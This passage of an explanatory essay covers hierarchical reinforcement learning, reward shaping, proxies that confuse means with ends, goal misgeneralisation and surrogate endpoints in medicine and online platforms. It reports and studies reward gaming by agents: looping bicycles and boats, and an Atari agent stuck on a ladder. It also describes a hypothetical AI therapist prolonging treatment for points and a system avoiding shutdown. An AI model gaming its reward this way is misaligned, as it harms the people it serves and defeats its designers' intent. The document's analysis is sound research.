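The exit values of −10 and −2 are right for only one goal. Suppose the next day's goal is one step from the near door and nine from the far one. A robot that keeps the old exit values still goes through the far door and walks 14 steps instead of 3. With twenty possible goals, it needs twenty pairs of exit values or a way to compute them for each new goal. A subtask that finds the nearest door needs no changes, but it will choose a poor door for some goals.

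Dietterich deliberately aimed for recursive optimality, the weaker kind, because an agent can solve a recursively optimal subtask without knowing why it is doing it, and can then reuse the solution elsewhere. The agent can also ignore everything that doesn't matter within the subtask, so it has less to learn. In his experiments, MAXQ-Q learned much faster than ordinary learning without subtasks when it could ignore irrelevant details. When it couldn't, it did about as well as an earlier hierarchical method, or worse. The speed therefore comes largely from considering only what matters within the subtask, which is also why the robot chooses the wrong door.

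A designer can choose between the two for each subtask. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which also uses the example of a room with two exits, notes that MAXQ lets the designer pass selected facts about the wider task into a subtask. If the "leave the room" subtask receives the robot's destination, the robot can learn which door to use for each destination. It then has more to learn, but only in subtasks where the designer expects the destination to matter.

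Some subtasks don't need the repair. In one of Dietterich's test problems, a taxi has to fetch a passenger and deliver her. Its "navigate" subtask takes a location and ends only when the taxi is there. Every way of completing the subtask leaves the taxi in the same place, so the quickest way is also best for the rest of the trip. Dietterich thinks nobody had noticed the problem before him because earlier researchers had studied subtasks with a single ending.

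Whether a subtask has a single ending depends on what the agent records about it. A shop can complete the subtask "Get 100 lamps on the shelf" with either of two suppliers, but 30 of the lamps from one supplier will be returned. If the agent records only "100 lamps", the two endings look the same to it, and it can't credit them differently.

### An option that always looks better

The same blindness can arise in a task with no subtasks, where the agent faces one choice again and again. In a game with two buttons, for example, pressing B earns one point for every B among the player's last ten choices, and pressing A earns three points more than pressing B would.

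Whatever the player has done before, A pays more than B on the present turn. But a player who always presses A earns 3 a turn, and one who always presses B earns 10. Pressing A once brings an extra 3 points now and lowers *h* by a tenth for the next ten turns, which costs 1 point on each of them. A player who doesn't discount is therefore 7 points worse off for every A. With discounting, B is the better choice when

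γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰ > 3,

which is true for any γ above about 0.76. A player who knows the rules needs only modest patience to press B.

Most people who don't know the rules don't find this out. *Individuals' insight into intrapersonal externalities* (2012) describes an experiment of this type by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and colleagues, in which each choice affected the payoffs of the next ten trials. Most participants didn't learn to make the choice that paid best overall and instead went for the larger immediate payoff. (An externality is normally a cost that falls on somebody else, but here it falls on the same person later.) Herrnstein and Vaughan had suggested in 1980 that choices follow a principle they called *melioration*, which means moving towards whichever option currently pays at the higher rate and ignoring the effect on the overall rate. In the button game, a person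 who does this presses A more and more often, and both buttons pay less and less.

Trying B doesn't correct the mistake. A player who has been pressing A for a long time and tries B once gets 0 points instead of 3. If the player then goes back to A, it gives 4 points for each of the next ten turns, so the benefit of B shows up as higher scores for A. A player who switches to B for good gets 0, 1 and 2 points before getting back to 3 on the fourth turn, and needs seven turns to make up the lost points.

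### Why a higher discount factor may not help

A learning program can make the same mistake, and in some programs γ has no influence on it. Common methods such as Q-learning score an action by its immediate payoff plus γ times the estimated value of the situation that follows. Suppose the program sees only the two buttons, so every situation looks the same to it, and it has one estimate, V, for all of them. While it is exploring, it presses each button at random half the time. On average *h* is then one half, so A pays 8 and B pays 5. The scores are

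A: 8 + γV  
B: 5 + γV.

The difference is 3 for every γ. Even if the program valued the distant future as highly as the present, it would still prefer A, because it cannot take into account that the two buttons lead to different futures.

The shop can end up in this position as well. Suppose a patient agent picks a supplier at random each week and compares the profits. By the time the refunds on cheap lamps arrive, the shop may be using either supplier, so on average the refunds take $450 off each week's profit, whichever supplier the shop is using. In the agent's records, the cheap supplier will stay $500 ahead. The agent's choices change a part of the state that it can't see, the number of faulty lamps in customers' homes.

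If the program in the button game had access to its last ten choices, it would learn separate values for the situations that A and B lead to. With a γ above 0.76, it would then learn to press B. The program can store its choices in memory, so the designer needn't add a sensor, but does have to know that past choices matter and roughly how far back.

A program that receives no observations can also learn that B is better if it explores in longer runs. When it alternates between 100 turns of A and 100 turns of B, A yields about 3.6 a turn on average and B about 9.5, because most of each button's effects now fall within its own run. Runs of 16 turns are just long enough to put B ahead.

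Or it can credit each choice with everything it received on that turn and the next ten, instead of relying on V. With random play, those totals average 7 points higher after a B than after an A. But the totals vary a lot because they also depend on the other choices made during those turns. By a rough calculation, the program needs about nine times as many tries to detect B's advantage over eleven turns as to detect A's advantage on a single turn. So for a while, a program that learns from both will have good evidence for A and hardly any for B.

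### Showing people the hidden state

If missing information about the state is part of the problem, showing people the state should improve their choices. Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, tested this with a game called "Farming on Mars". Players repeatedly choose between two robots, trying to produce as much oxygen as possible over the whole experiment. One robot, the short-term option, always produces more on the current trial. But the more often a player has chosen the other robot, the long-term option, in the last nine trials, the more both robots produce. That count ranges from zero to nine, so the game has ten states, which players aren't told about.

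Some players also saw a row of ten lights that indicated the current state, and they chose better than players without such cues. The lights helped more when they made it easier to apply what a player had learned in one state to the next. Gureckis and Love conclude that cues that fit the state of the task help people overcome the "impulsive appeal" of short-term rewards. Otto, Gureckis and colleagues (2009), in *Navigating through abstract decision spaces*, likewise report that people find such games difficult and that simple cues about the state may help.

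In a follow-up, *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning*, Zaval and Gureckis (2010) varied how much the lights revealed. They had 180 students play 500 trials each, in four groups of about 45 that saw zero, two, five or ten lights. With ten lights, each state had its own light. With five lights, each light stood for two states, and with two lights, each stood for five.

On any trial, the short-term robot gave 10 points more than the long-term robot. But the rewards from both robots rose with the number of long-term choices among the player's last nine, and were 70 points higher after nine such choices than after none. Always choosing the short-term robot therefore earned 40 points a trial, while always choosing the long-term robot earned 100. (The formulas printed in the paper have the two robots reversed, which contradicts its description of the game.)

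Students with ten lights chose the long-term robot significantly more often than those with two or five, and those with five did no better than chance. But the advantage of ten lights over no lights was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.06), so this experiment is better evidence that ambiguous cues do harm than that complete cues help. The two studies from 2009 are stronger evidence for the second claim.

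The five lights were arranged in a circle, and the active light went round twice as a player moved from the worst state to the best. Halfway there, it was back in the same position as in the worst state. In a second experiment with 40 students, Zaval and Gureckis compared this display with one in which the light went round only once. The share of long-term choices was about the same, at 52% and 54%. But some of the students with the double loop spent disproportionately long around the halfway point. They were apparently trying to keep the light from returning to a position they had learned to associate with low rewards in the worst state, although continuing would have earned them more.

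### Could it be impatience after all?

A person who presses A may know the rules and prefer the 3 points now. In the button game, an informed player with γ below 0.76 makes the same choices as a patient player who doesn't know that *h* exists.

Ordinary discounting is unlikely to explain the experiment with the lights. Each long-term choice gave up 10 points and added about 7.8 to each of the next nine payoffs, so an informed player would prefer the short-term robot only with a γ below about 0.56 per trial. The students played 500 trials in an hour, about one every seven seconds, so at that rate of discounting a dollar due in one minute would be worth less than a cent. A present-biased player would need a β below one seventh to prefer the short-term robot. The students could not buy anything with the points during the game, and they received their bonus of $2 to $5 at the end.

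The effect of the lights in the 2009 experiments supports the same conclusion. A display of the state would not improve the choices of a player who knew the rules but didn't care about later trials. If the lights improved choices, at least some players must have cared enough about later payoffs to pursue them but lacked the information to do so.

Yet people can find an immediate reward hard to pass up even when the wait for a better one is only a few seconds, and more information can make this worse. UT Austin's *Armed with Information, People Make Poor Choices, Study Finds* (2010) describes another experiment with short- and long-term payoffs, run over 250 trials. Some participants received full and accurate information about what they were giving up in the short term for a long-term gain. They took the quick payoff more than twice as often as participants who received false information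 or none. Love, who also worked on the Mars experiments, compares them to a student who stays home to study, hears that he missed a good party, and is less likely to study next time.

This may be temptation, but melioration predicts the same result. A player who sees only the payoff of the chosen button has to compare runs of A with runs of B, and if the runs are long enough, B turns out better. A player who also sees what the other button would have paid learns on every turn that A is better by 3. That information is accurate for the present turn, but it doesn't show how the current choice changes later payoffs.

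By changing one thing at a time, a designer can test whether a learning program presses A because it discounts the future too heavily or because it can't observe the state. If the program switches to B once its input includes its last ten choices, its γ was already high enough. If it still presses A, the designer can raise γ and check whether it switches. A program with both problems will press A after either change alone, so a failed fix doesn't rule out the problem it was meant to solve.

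## What happens when a means is rewarded as if it were the end?

The shop owner wants cheap stock only because it increases profit, but a bonus for saving on stock gives the agent a reason to buy cheap stock whether or not this increases profit.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment of AI safety, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed that a sub-goal should instead get all its desirability from its parent goal, and keep it only as long as the agent wants the parent goal and expects the sub-goal to lead to it. In his example, doing A is worth 14.81 more than not doing it, so an event with an 83% chance of leading to A is worth 12.29. When the advantage of A drops to 10.06, the event's worth drops to 8.35. If the event no longer led to A, it would be worth nothing. An agent built this way would stop ordering cheap lamps as soon as it saw that they lowered the year's profit.

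Yudkowsky calls it a *subgoal stomp* when a sub-goal undermines the goal above it. In his example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and the AI kills everyone by turning the solar system into computing hardware. He sees two obvious causes. First, the AI may not look far enough ahead to notice the harm. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as AI becomes more intelligent, and suggests that the AI look further ahead when it detects simple warning signs, such as an action affecting a large mass of matter. Second, the designer may make the solution the AI's top goal, although it was only a sub-goal for the designer. More foresight doesn't help in this case, because the AI was never given the designer's reasons for wanting the solution.

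The entry on subgoal stomp at LessWrong, an online forum, also describes two ways it can happen, but only the designer's error appears in both accounts. In the entry's example of that error, a software manager pays her staff a bonus for every bug they find and fix, and the engineers then produce plenty of easy bugs. In the other case, the agent starts with the right goal, and a fault later turns one of its sub-goals into the top goal. This can also happen to people, for example when they work for money to live better and end up caring only about the money. The entry equates subgoal stomp with *goal displacement*, an older term for an instrumental value that becomes a terminal one. That fits the manager and the people who come to care only about money, but not Yudkowsky's AI with the short forecast, whose sub-goal remains a sub-goal.

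### The bicycle that rode in circles

Designers often add rewards for sub-goals to speed up learning, a practice known as *reward shaping*. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a soccer program with an extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Something like this happened to Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On every lap it collected reward for the part that led towards the goal, and the rest cost it nothing. (Some later accounts have the bicycle circling the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled its starting point.)

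In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal at the end. Every move loses 1 point, and entering the goal earns 100. The designer then adds 3 points for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. Going straight to the goal earns 106. An agent that doesn't discount future rewards can earn more than that by going back and forth often enough, and it never has a reason to stop.

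### A bonus that a loop can't collect

In this example, the designer could simply take away 3 points for each move back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the bonus

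F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and γ is 1, each step forward earns a bonus of 3 and each step back incurs a penalty of 3. The agent then loses 2 points by going forward and back, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

To see why this works in general, add up the discounted bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

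The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every later potential except the last, so after T steps the sum is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

With γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). (With γ = 1, the task has to end, and the designer sets the potential of the end state to zero.) The agent can't change the state it starts in, so the bonuses shift every policy's score by the same amount and don't change which policy is best.

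*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a single step in a loop may still earn a positive bonus. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is in a state with a potential of −10. Staying there earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point per step, while leaving for an end state with a potential of zero earns 10 points. The agent's discounted bonuses add up to exactly 10 however long it waits before leaving, so they give it no incentive to stay.

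Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy look best in some environment, so a designer needs to know more about the environment before using one.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state. The best achievable shaped score is then zero from every state, so the agent has no later gain to plan for. It only has to choose the action with the highest immediate shaped reward, so looking one step ahead is enough. The exit values of −10 and −2 in the two-door room played the same role for one subtask. A person's approval of single steps could also serve as this kind of shaping, if the person judged each step by its effect on the long-run prospects. A designer who knew all the true values would hardly need to train the agent, but an estimate can still help.

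Sub-goals can supply that estimate. Klassen describes a test problem where an agent must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the journey's estimated length, which is 4 points if the journey takes about 20 steps. The agent earns credit when it reaches a flag but gains nothing by staying there.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given potential-based bonuses learns exactly like one that gets no bonuses but takes its initial value estimates from the potentials. The bonus therefore acts as an initial guess about value, which experience can correct. Sutton and Barto advise against using the reward to tell an agent how to reach its goal, and it is safer to put that advice in the initial estimates. A sub-goal's desirability then depends on a prediction, as Yudkowsky wanted.

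Designers don't always follow this rule. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards that language models write for other learning programs, which aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The agent can't repeatedly collect a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone, but the bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. A bonus at every step is worse, because it can encourage the agent to draw out the task.

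### Paying for prospects

A potential-based bonus rewards the agent for improving its prospects. A designer can easily make the mistake of rewarding the agent for *having* good prospects, at every step it spends in a promising state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward of this second kind can lead to the worst possible result.

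Their agent maximises its average reward per step over unlimited time, so it doesn't discount at all. The value of a state, V*, is then a relative measure: how much more than the long-run average the agent can expect to collect in total from that state onwards if it acts optimally. A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* the true reward r with value if it is a mixture of the two, apart from a change of scale and a constant:

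c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*, with c > 0 and 0 < β ≤ 1.

The number β is the *degree of conflation*. At β = 1, the proxy rewards the agent for its prospects alone. The scale c and the constant k don't affect which policy is best.

Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the *common state*, the reward is 0 and "move" succeeds with a small probability ε, so the agent needs 1/ε attempts on average to reach the *instrumental goal*, where it loses 1 point per step. From there, "move" takes it to the *terminal goal*, where it receives M points and returns to the common state. The best policy is always to move, and the worst is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, losing 1 point per step forever.

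Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. A full cycle takes 100 + 1 + 1 = 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives a reward of 1 instead of −1.

| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, compared with the common state | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
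| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 20 |

Under the proxy reward, the cycle earns 21 points in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays, and loses 1 point per step under the true reward.

This proxy has a degree of conflation of only about 0.10, but at these settings any degree above about 0.061 misleads the agent. The threshold is so low because the instrumental goal has almost as much value as the terminal goal. An agent at the instrumental goal has finished the long wait and is one step away from 20 points. Each 0.01 of conflation therefore raises the reward there by about 0.2 points, so a degree of about 0.10 raises it from −1 to 1.

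Whether the proxy misleads the agent depends on how long the wait is. Staying beats the cycle when

1 > 21ε / (1 + 2ε), which is the same as ε < 1/19.

If ε is 0.1, for example, the cycle takes only 12 steps and earns 1.75 per step under the proxy. The agent then keeps moving and earns a true reward of about 1.58 per step, the most it can get. A designer who tested the proxy only with short waits would find nothing wrong with it.

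Theorem 1 generalises the example. For any minimum degree of conflation β\*, however small, every policy that is best under the proxy earns a true reward of −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses the conditions ε < β\*/3 and M > 9/β\*², so for β\* = 0.1 it needs ε below 0.033 and M above 900. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since the worked example already goes wrong with M = 20.

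### How people's choices can produce such a reward

A reward that confuses means with ends can also arise when an AI assistant infers it from a person's choices. Marklund and colleagues describe a person, Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant can't tell from this choice alone whether she likes vegetables or chose them only for her health. If she likes them, it should cook them more often, but if she chose them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

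Many systems learn a reward function by showing people two short recordings of an agent's behaviour and asking which they prefer. The standard method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2017, assumes that people tend to pick the recording with more reward. But they may pick the one that leaves the agent in a more promising position.

Theorem 2 describes what the method then learns. Suppose each recording shows a single step, both recordings start in the same state, and people judge them by the reward at the start plus the value of the state at the end. The reward at the start is the same in both, so only the difference in value affects the choice. The method treats this as a difference in reward. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is the highest degree of conflation (β =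 1).

By Theorem 3, an agent that optimises this learned reward in the three-state example truly earns −1 per step whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²).

This condition is easy to meet, since M only has to exceed about 1.01 when ε is 0.01 and 2.33 when ε is 0.5. A short wait therefore no longer protects the agent the way it did with the milder proxy.

Both theorems idealise the people who make the choices. Theorem 3 assumes they know the optimal value of every state, which real people don't. With recordings longer than a single step, the method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, but they prove it only for single steps.

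The outcome could be quite different if people judged the action instead of the state it leads to. Marklund and colleagues cite W. Bradley Knox and colleagues (2024) on rewards that measure an action's *advantage*, which is how it compares with the best available action. At the instrumental goal, staying has an advantage of about −1.19 and moving has an advantage of 0, so the agent moves on. Such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, for much the same reason that a potential-based bonus does. In Knox's experiments, however, agents performed poorly in several environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

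### Patience doesn't help

The agent at the instrumental goal is as far-sighted as an agent can be. It has compared the long-run results of staying and moving, and it has chosen correctly according to its own reward.

Making the agent impatient would improve its behaviour. Suppose it discounts the proxy reward by a factor γ per step and has just arrived at the instrumental goal. It can either get 20 points on the next step, followed by a long wait, or collect 1 point per step indefinitely. If γ is below about 0.96, the 20 points are worth more, and the agent moves on as the designer intended. If γ is higher, it stays. Similarly, the bicycle in the row of four positions rides to the goal if γ is below about 0.995 and goes back and forth forever if γ is higher.

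When an agent clings to an intermediate step, its owner has to correct the reward rather than adjust γ. The agent looks short-sighted, so the owner may be tempted to raise γ, but in both examples that would leave the agent stuck, or get it stuck if it wasn't before. Lowering γ enough to free the agent may also make it ignore late penalties elsewhere.

### Where to expect the problem

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. First, some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Second, the agent can often visit other states that offer high value but have a true reward well below average. In the three-state example, the terminal goal has the first property because the agent must wait after reaching it, and the instrumental goal has the second because the agent can stay there.

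In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with reward functions learned from human feedback. In one of these games, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key and complete the level. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once. The learned reward function also rewarded the agent for standing at the top of the ladder, where it could remain without ending the game, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

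In another of the games, Private Eye, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and kept collecting learned reward without catching him. It sometimes jumped towards him but missed. Marklund and colleagues think the agent also received learned reward for *almost* catching the suspect, which they treat as a separate problem. Hand-written rewards have led to similar loops. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark reported in 2016 that an agent that earned points for hitting targets along a boat race course drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap.

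A hypothetical AI therapist shows how the problem might arise outside games. A therapist who treats a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask him to resist an urge to wash his hands, first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. Suppose the AI learns its reward from choices between transcripts of such sessions, and the reward comes to include points for each short success. Because a cured patient stops coming and brings no more points, the AI does best by asking for one-minute efforts forever. Marklund and colleagues expect a well-intentioned provider to notice and fix this, but the AI might then settle on another intermediate step that also needs fixing.

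They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. If the user's terminal goal is for the system to shut down, a reward that treats means as ends also rewards the system for steps towards shutdown. The system may then stay on to keep taking those steps. This differs from the better-known worry that a system will avoid shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The agent on the ladder fits their explanation well, but nobody has measured how far its reward function conflated reward and value.

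### When the agent picks up the means by itself

Sometimes the designer rewards the right thing and the agent still learns to pursue the means. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent learns a goal that works in training but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations.

In the best-known case, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a simple game to open chests with keys. According to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the agent developed the goal of collecting keys alongside the goal of opening chests. When placed in environments with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. As long as an agent needs nearly every key it finds, a reward for opening chests gives it little reason to stop valuing keys. Once there are more keys than it can use, the two goals call for different behaviour. The agent resembles the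 workaholic more than the manager who pays for bugs, although opening chests may never have been its only goal.

Thorstad also mentions an agent that Shah and colleagues trained in 2022 to harvest trees. It trained where trees were plentiful and learned to chop them as quickly as possible. It did the same in new environments and destroyed the forest its later harvests depended on.

Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that we can learn much about language models from such cases. He argues that goals are less likely to go wrong when training covers a broader range of situations, and language models learn from text on nearly every area of human knowledge. When he asked GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, whether it would collect keys without opening chests, it answered that this would be counterproductive because the game rewards opened chests. Thorstad accepts that language models will sometimes misgeneralise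 their goals. His main claim is that no known case comes close to the degree needed for an AI to disempower humanity, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems.

The argument from broad training is plausible, and it applies directly to the key collector, whose training was so narrow. GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence. It shows that the model can tell a means from an end when asked, but the model wasn't playing the game and had no training that made keys rewarding. Experiments on goal drift test more directly whether language-model agents keep to the end they were given during long tasks.

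Understanding the goal does not protect a model from a wrong reward either. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, even if the model could explain why the behaviour is a mistake. The hypothetical therapist might describe the proper treatment perfectly and still learn to keep its patient at one minute.

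## When can early feedback stand in for a late outcome?

By the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the frequent extra heartbeats some people have after a heart attack. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled patients' death rate. It had seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives, because survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly.

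The trial recruited survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients entered a first phase, in which doctors tried encainide, flecainide and moricizine and monitored the patients' heartbeats. One of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%), whom the investigators then assigned at random to an active drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count of deaths on the two drugs was slightly higher.

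| | Active drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

Every patient in this comparison had already passed the early test, because the investigators included only people whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. The doctors were in the same position as the shop agent in week ten, whose records showed good profits and no returned lamps. More patience or a better goal wouldn't have helped the doctors, who already cared about survival but were wrong about how the heartbeat related to it.

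### What a valid stand-in needs

Medical researchers call an early measurement a *surrogate* when they use it in place of a later outcome. In 1989, the year of the trial's first report, the statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is justified. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogate therefore has to predict the outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect on it. For the heart drugs, capturing the whole effect would mean that

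P(death | heartbeat, treatment) = P(death | heartbeat).

For a patient's heartbeat to stand in for the late outcome, a doctor who already knows the heartbeat shouldn't change her estimate of the risk when she learns which treatment the patient received. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic, and the heart drugs fell far short of it.

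*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the heart drugs to illustrate the *surrogate paradox*: a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. A small example shows how all three can be true at once. Suppose 1,000 patients take a placebo and 1,000 take a drug. (The figures are invented.)

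| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a calm heartbeat | 300 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 6 (2%) | 48 (6%) |
| Patients with an irregular heartbeat | 700 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 28 (4%) | 24 (12%) |
| All deaths | 34 | 72 |

The drug raises the number of patients with a calm heartbeat from 300 to 800. In both groups, these patients die half as often as the others. A researcher who knew only the placebo group's death rates would expect 24 deaths on the drug, 16 among patients with a calm heartbeat and 8 among the others, which is ten fewer than on placebo. But the drug also triples every patient's risk of death through an effect that doesn't show in the heartbeat, so 72 die.

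The paradox can also arise when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose half of a streaming service's subscribers have plenty of free time. They watch 20 hours a week, and 90% of them renew. The other half watch 5 hours a week, and 60% renew. Across subscribers, each extra hour is associated with a renewal rate 2 percentage points higher. The service then starts playing the next episode automatically, which adds three hours to everyone's week, and its analysts forecast that the renewal rate will rise by 6 points. But heavy viewers renewed because they had free time. Each added hour lowers the renewal rate by 1 point, so the rate falls by 3 points.

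*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of this pattern, in which engagement rises at first but fewer users stay in the long term. Statistical checks may miss it. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that data can satisfy Prentice's criteria even when the effects on the surrogate and on the outcome have no causal link, because the criteria leave out common causes such as free time.

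### Combining several early measurements

If one early measurement misses part of a treatment's effect, several together may miss less. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method that requires two sets of data. One comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and what happened soon afterwards. The other comes from older records, which include the same early measurements and the late outcome but not the treatment.

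From the older records, the researcher estimates the average late outcome Y for people with early measurements s and background characteristics x:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

This prediction is called the *surrogate index*. The researcher then calculates it for everyone in the experiment and compares its average between treated and untreated people.

Suppose a school wants to know whether smaller classes will help more pupils graduate. In its experiment, smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In records of earlier pupils, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.3 percentage points higher. Years before anyone in the experiment graduates, the school can forecast that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

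Athey and colleagues name three assumptions behind such a forecast. *Unconfoundedness* means treated and untreated people don't differ in hidden ways that affect the results. Random assignment guarantees this. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's condition, applied to all the early measurements together. It fails if smaller classes also improve skills that help pupils later but don't show up in test scores. *Comparability* means the same early results predict the same late outcome in both sets of data. The school's forecast would be wrong if test scores mattered less for graduation now than when the older pupils took the tests.

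Nobody can test the surrogacy assumption with only the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues could check their method on a job-training programme in California because it had nine years of results. They set aside the late results from one location, Riverside, and used three other locations to learn how early results predict late ones. With the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, they came close to the programme's true long-run effects in Riverside. For average employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than with the nine-year results, because the index leaves out later variation unrelated to the training.

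The standard error measures chance variation, not the error that arises when any of the three assumptions fails, so a forecast with a smaller standard error can still be wrong. Adding measurements doesn't guarantee that surrogacy holds. In the heart trial, fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other non-fatal problems were about equally common with the drugs and the placebo, so an index that included all of them would probably still have missed the danger.

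Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched known long-run results, so that researchers could reuse the six-quarter index for similar training programmes. People have to judge how similar a new case must be, even when the outcome is known. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the heart trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom the trial had no data.

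### When something optimises the surrogate

In the cases so far, someone chose a treatment without trying to maximise early results, then used those results to judge it. An optimiser instead searches for the treatment that scores best on the early results. Its search includes treatments unlike any in the older records.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how early feedback can mislead teams that run online platforms. A team may find that people who use an app on day 7 are often still using it on day 60, and so start sending a notification every seven days. Suppose 40% of new users normally open the app on day 7. Half of them still use it on day 60, compared with 10% of the others, so 26% of all new users stay. The notification raises day-7 use to 60%, and if the old rates still held, 34% would stay. But people who open the app because of the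 notification have no new reason to come back, so only 26% stay, or fewer if the notifications annoy them.

A surrogate that works for nearly every possible change can still fail for the ones an optimiser picks. Suppose a program can choose among 1,000 changes. The surrogate is accurate for 990 of them, and the best of these raises the surrogate by 1 point. The other ten each raise it by 5 points in some new way that does nothing for the late outcome. A program that picks the highest score will choose one of the ten every time. A person who picks changes for other reasons would seldom come across them.

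This may partly explain why the companies' experience sounds reassuring. Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. The workshop experts also found that the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the same outcome the company cares about in the long run, was often hard to beat.

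Most of these experiments tested ordinary, human-designed changes, and two months is a short time. The evidence is also selective. Teams usually stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long-running ones tend to have modest effects. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is still scarce.

The known exceptions mostly involve content quality. Facebook switched off some of the rules that demoted low-quality posts for a random group of users. The rules against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertising mattered most. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube did the opposite and ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

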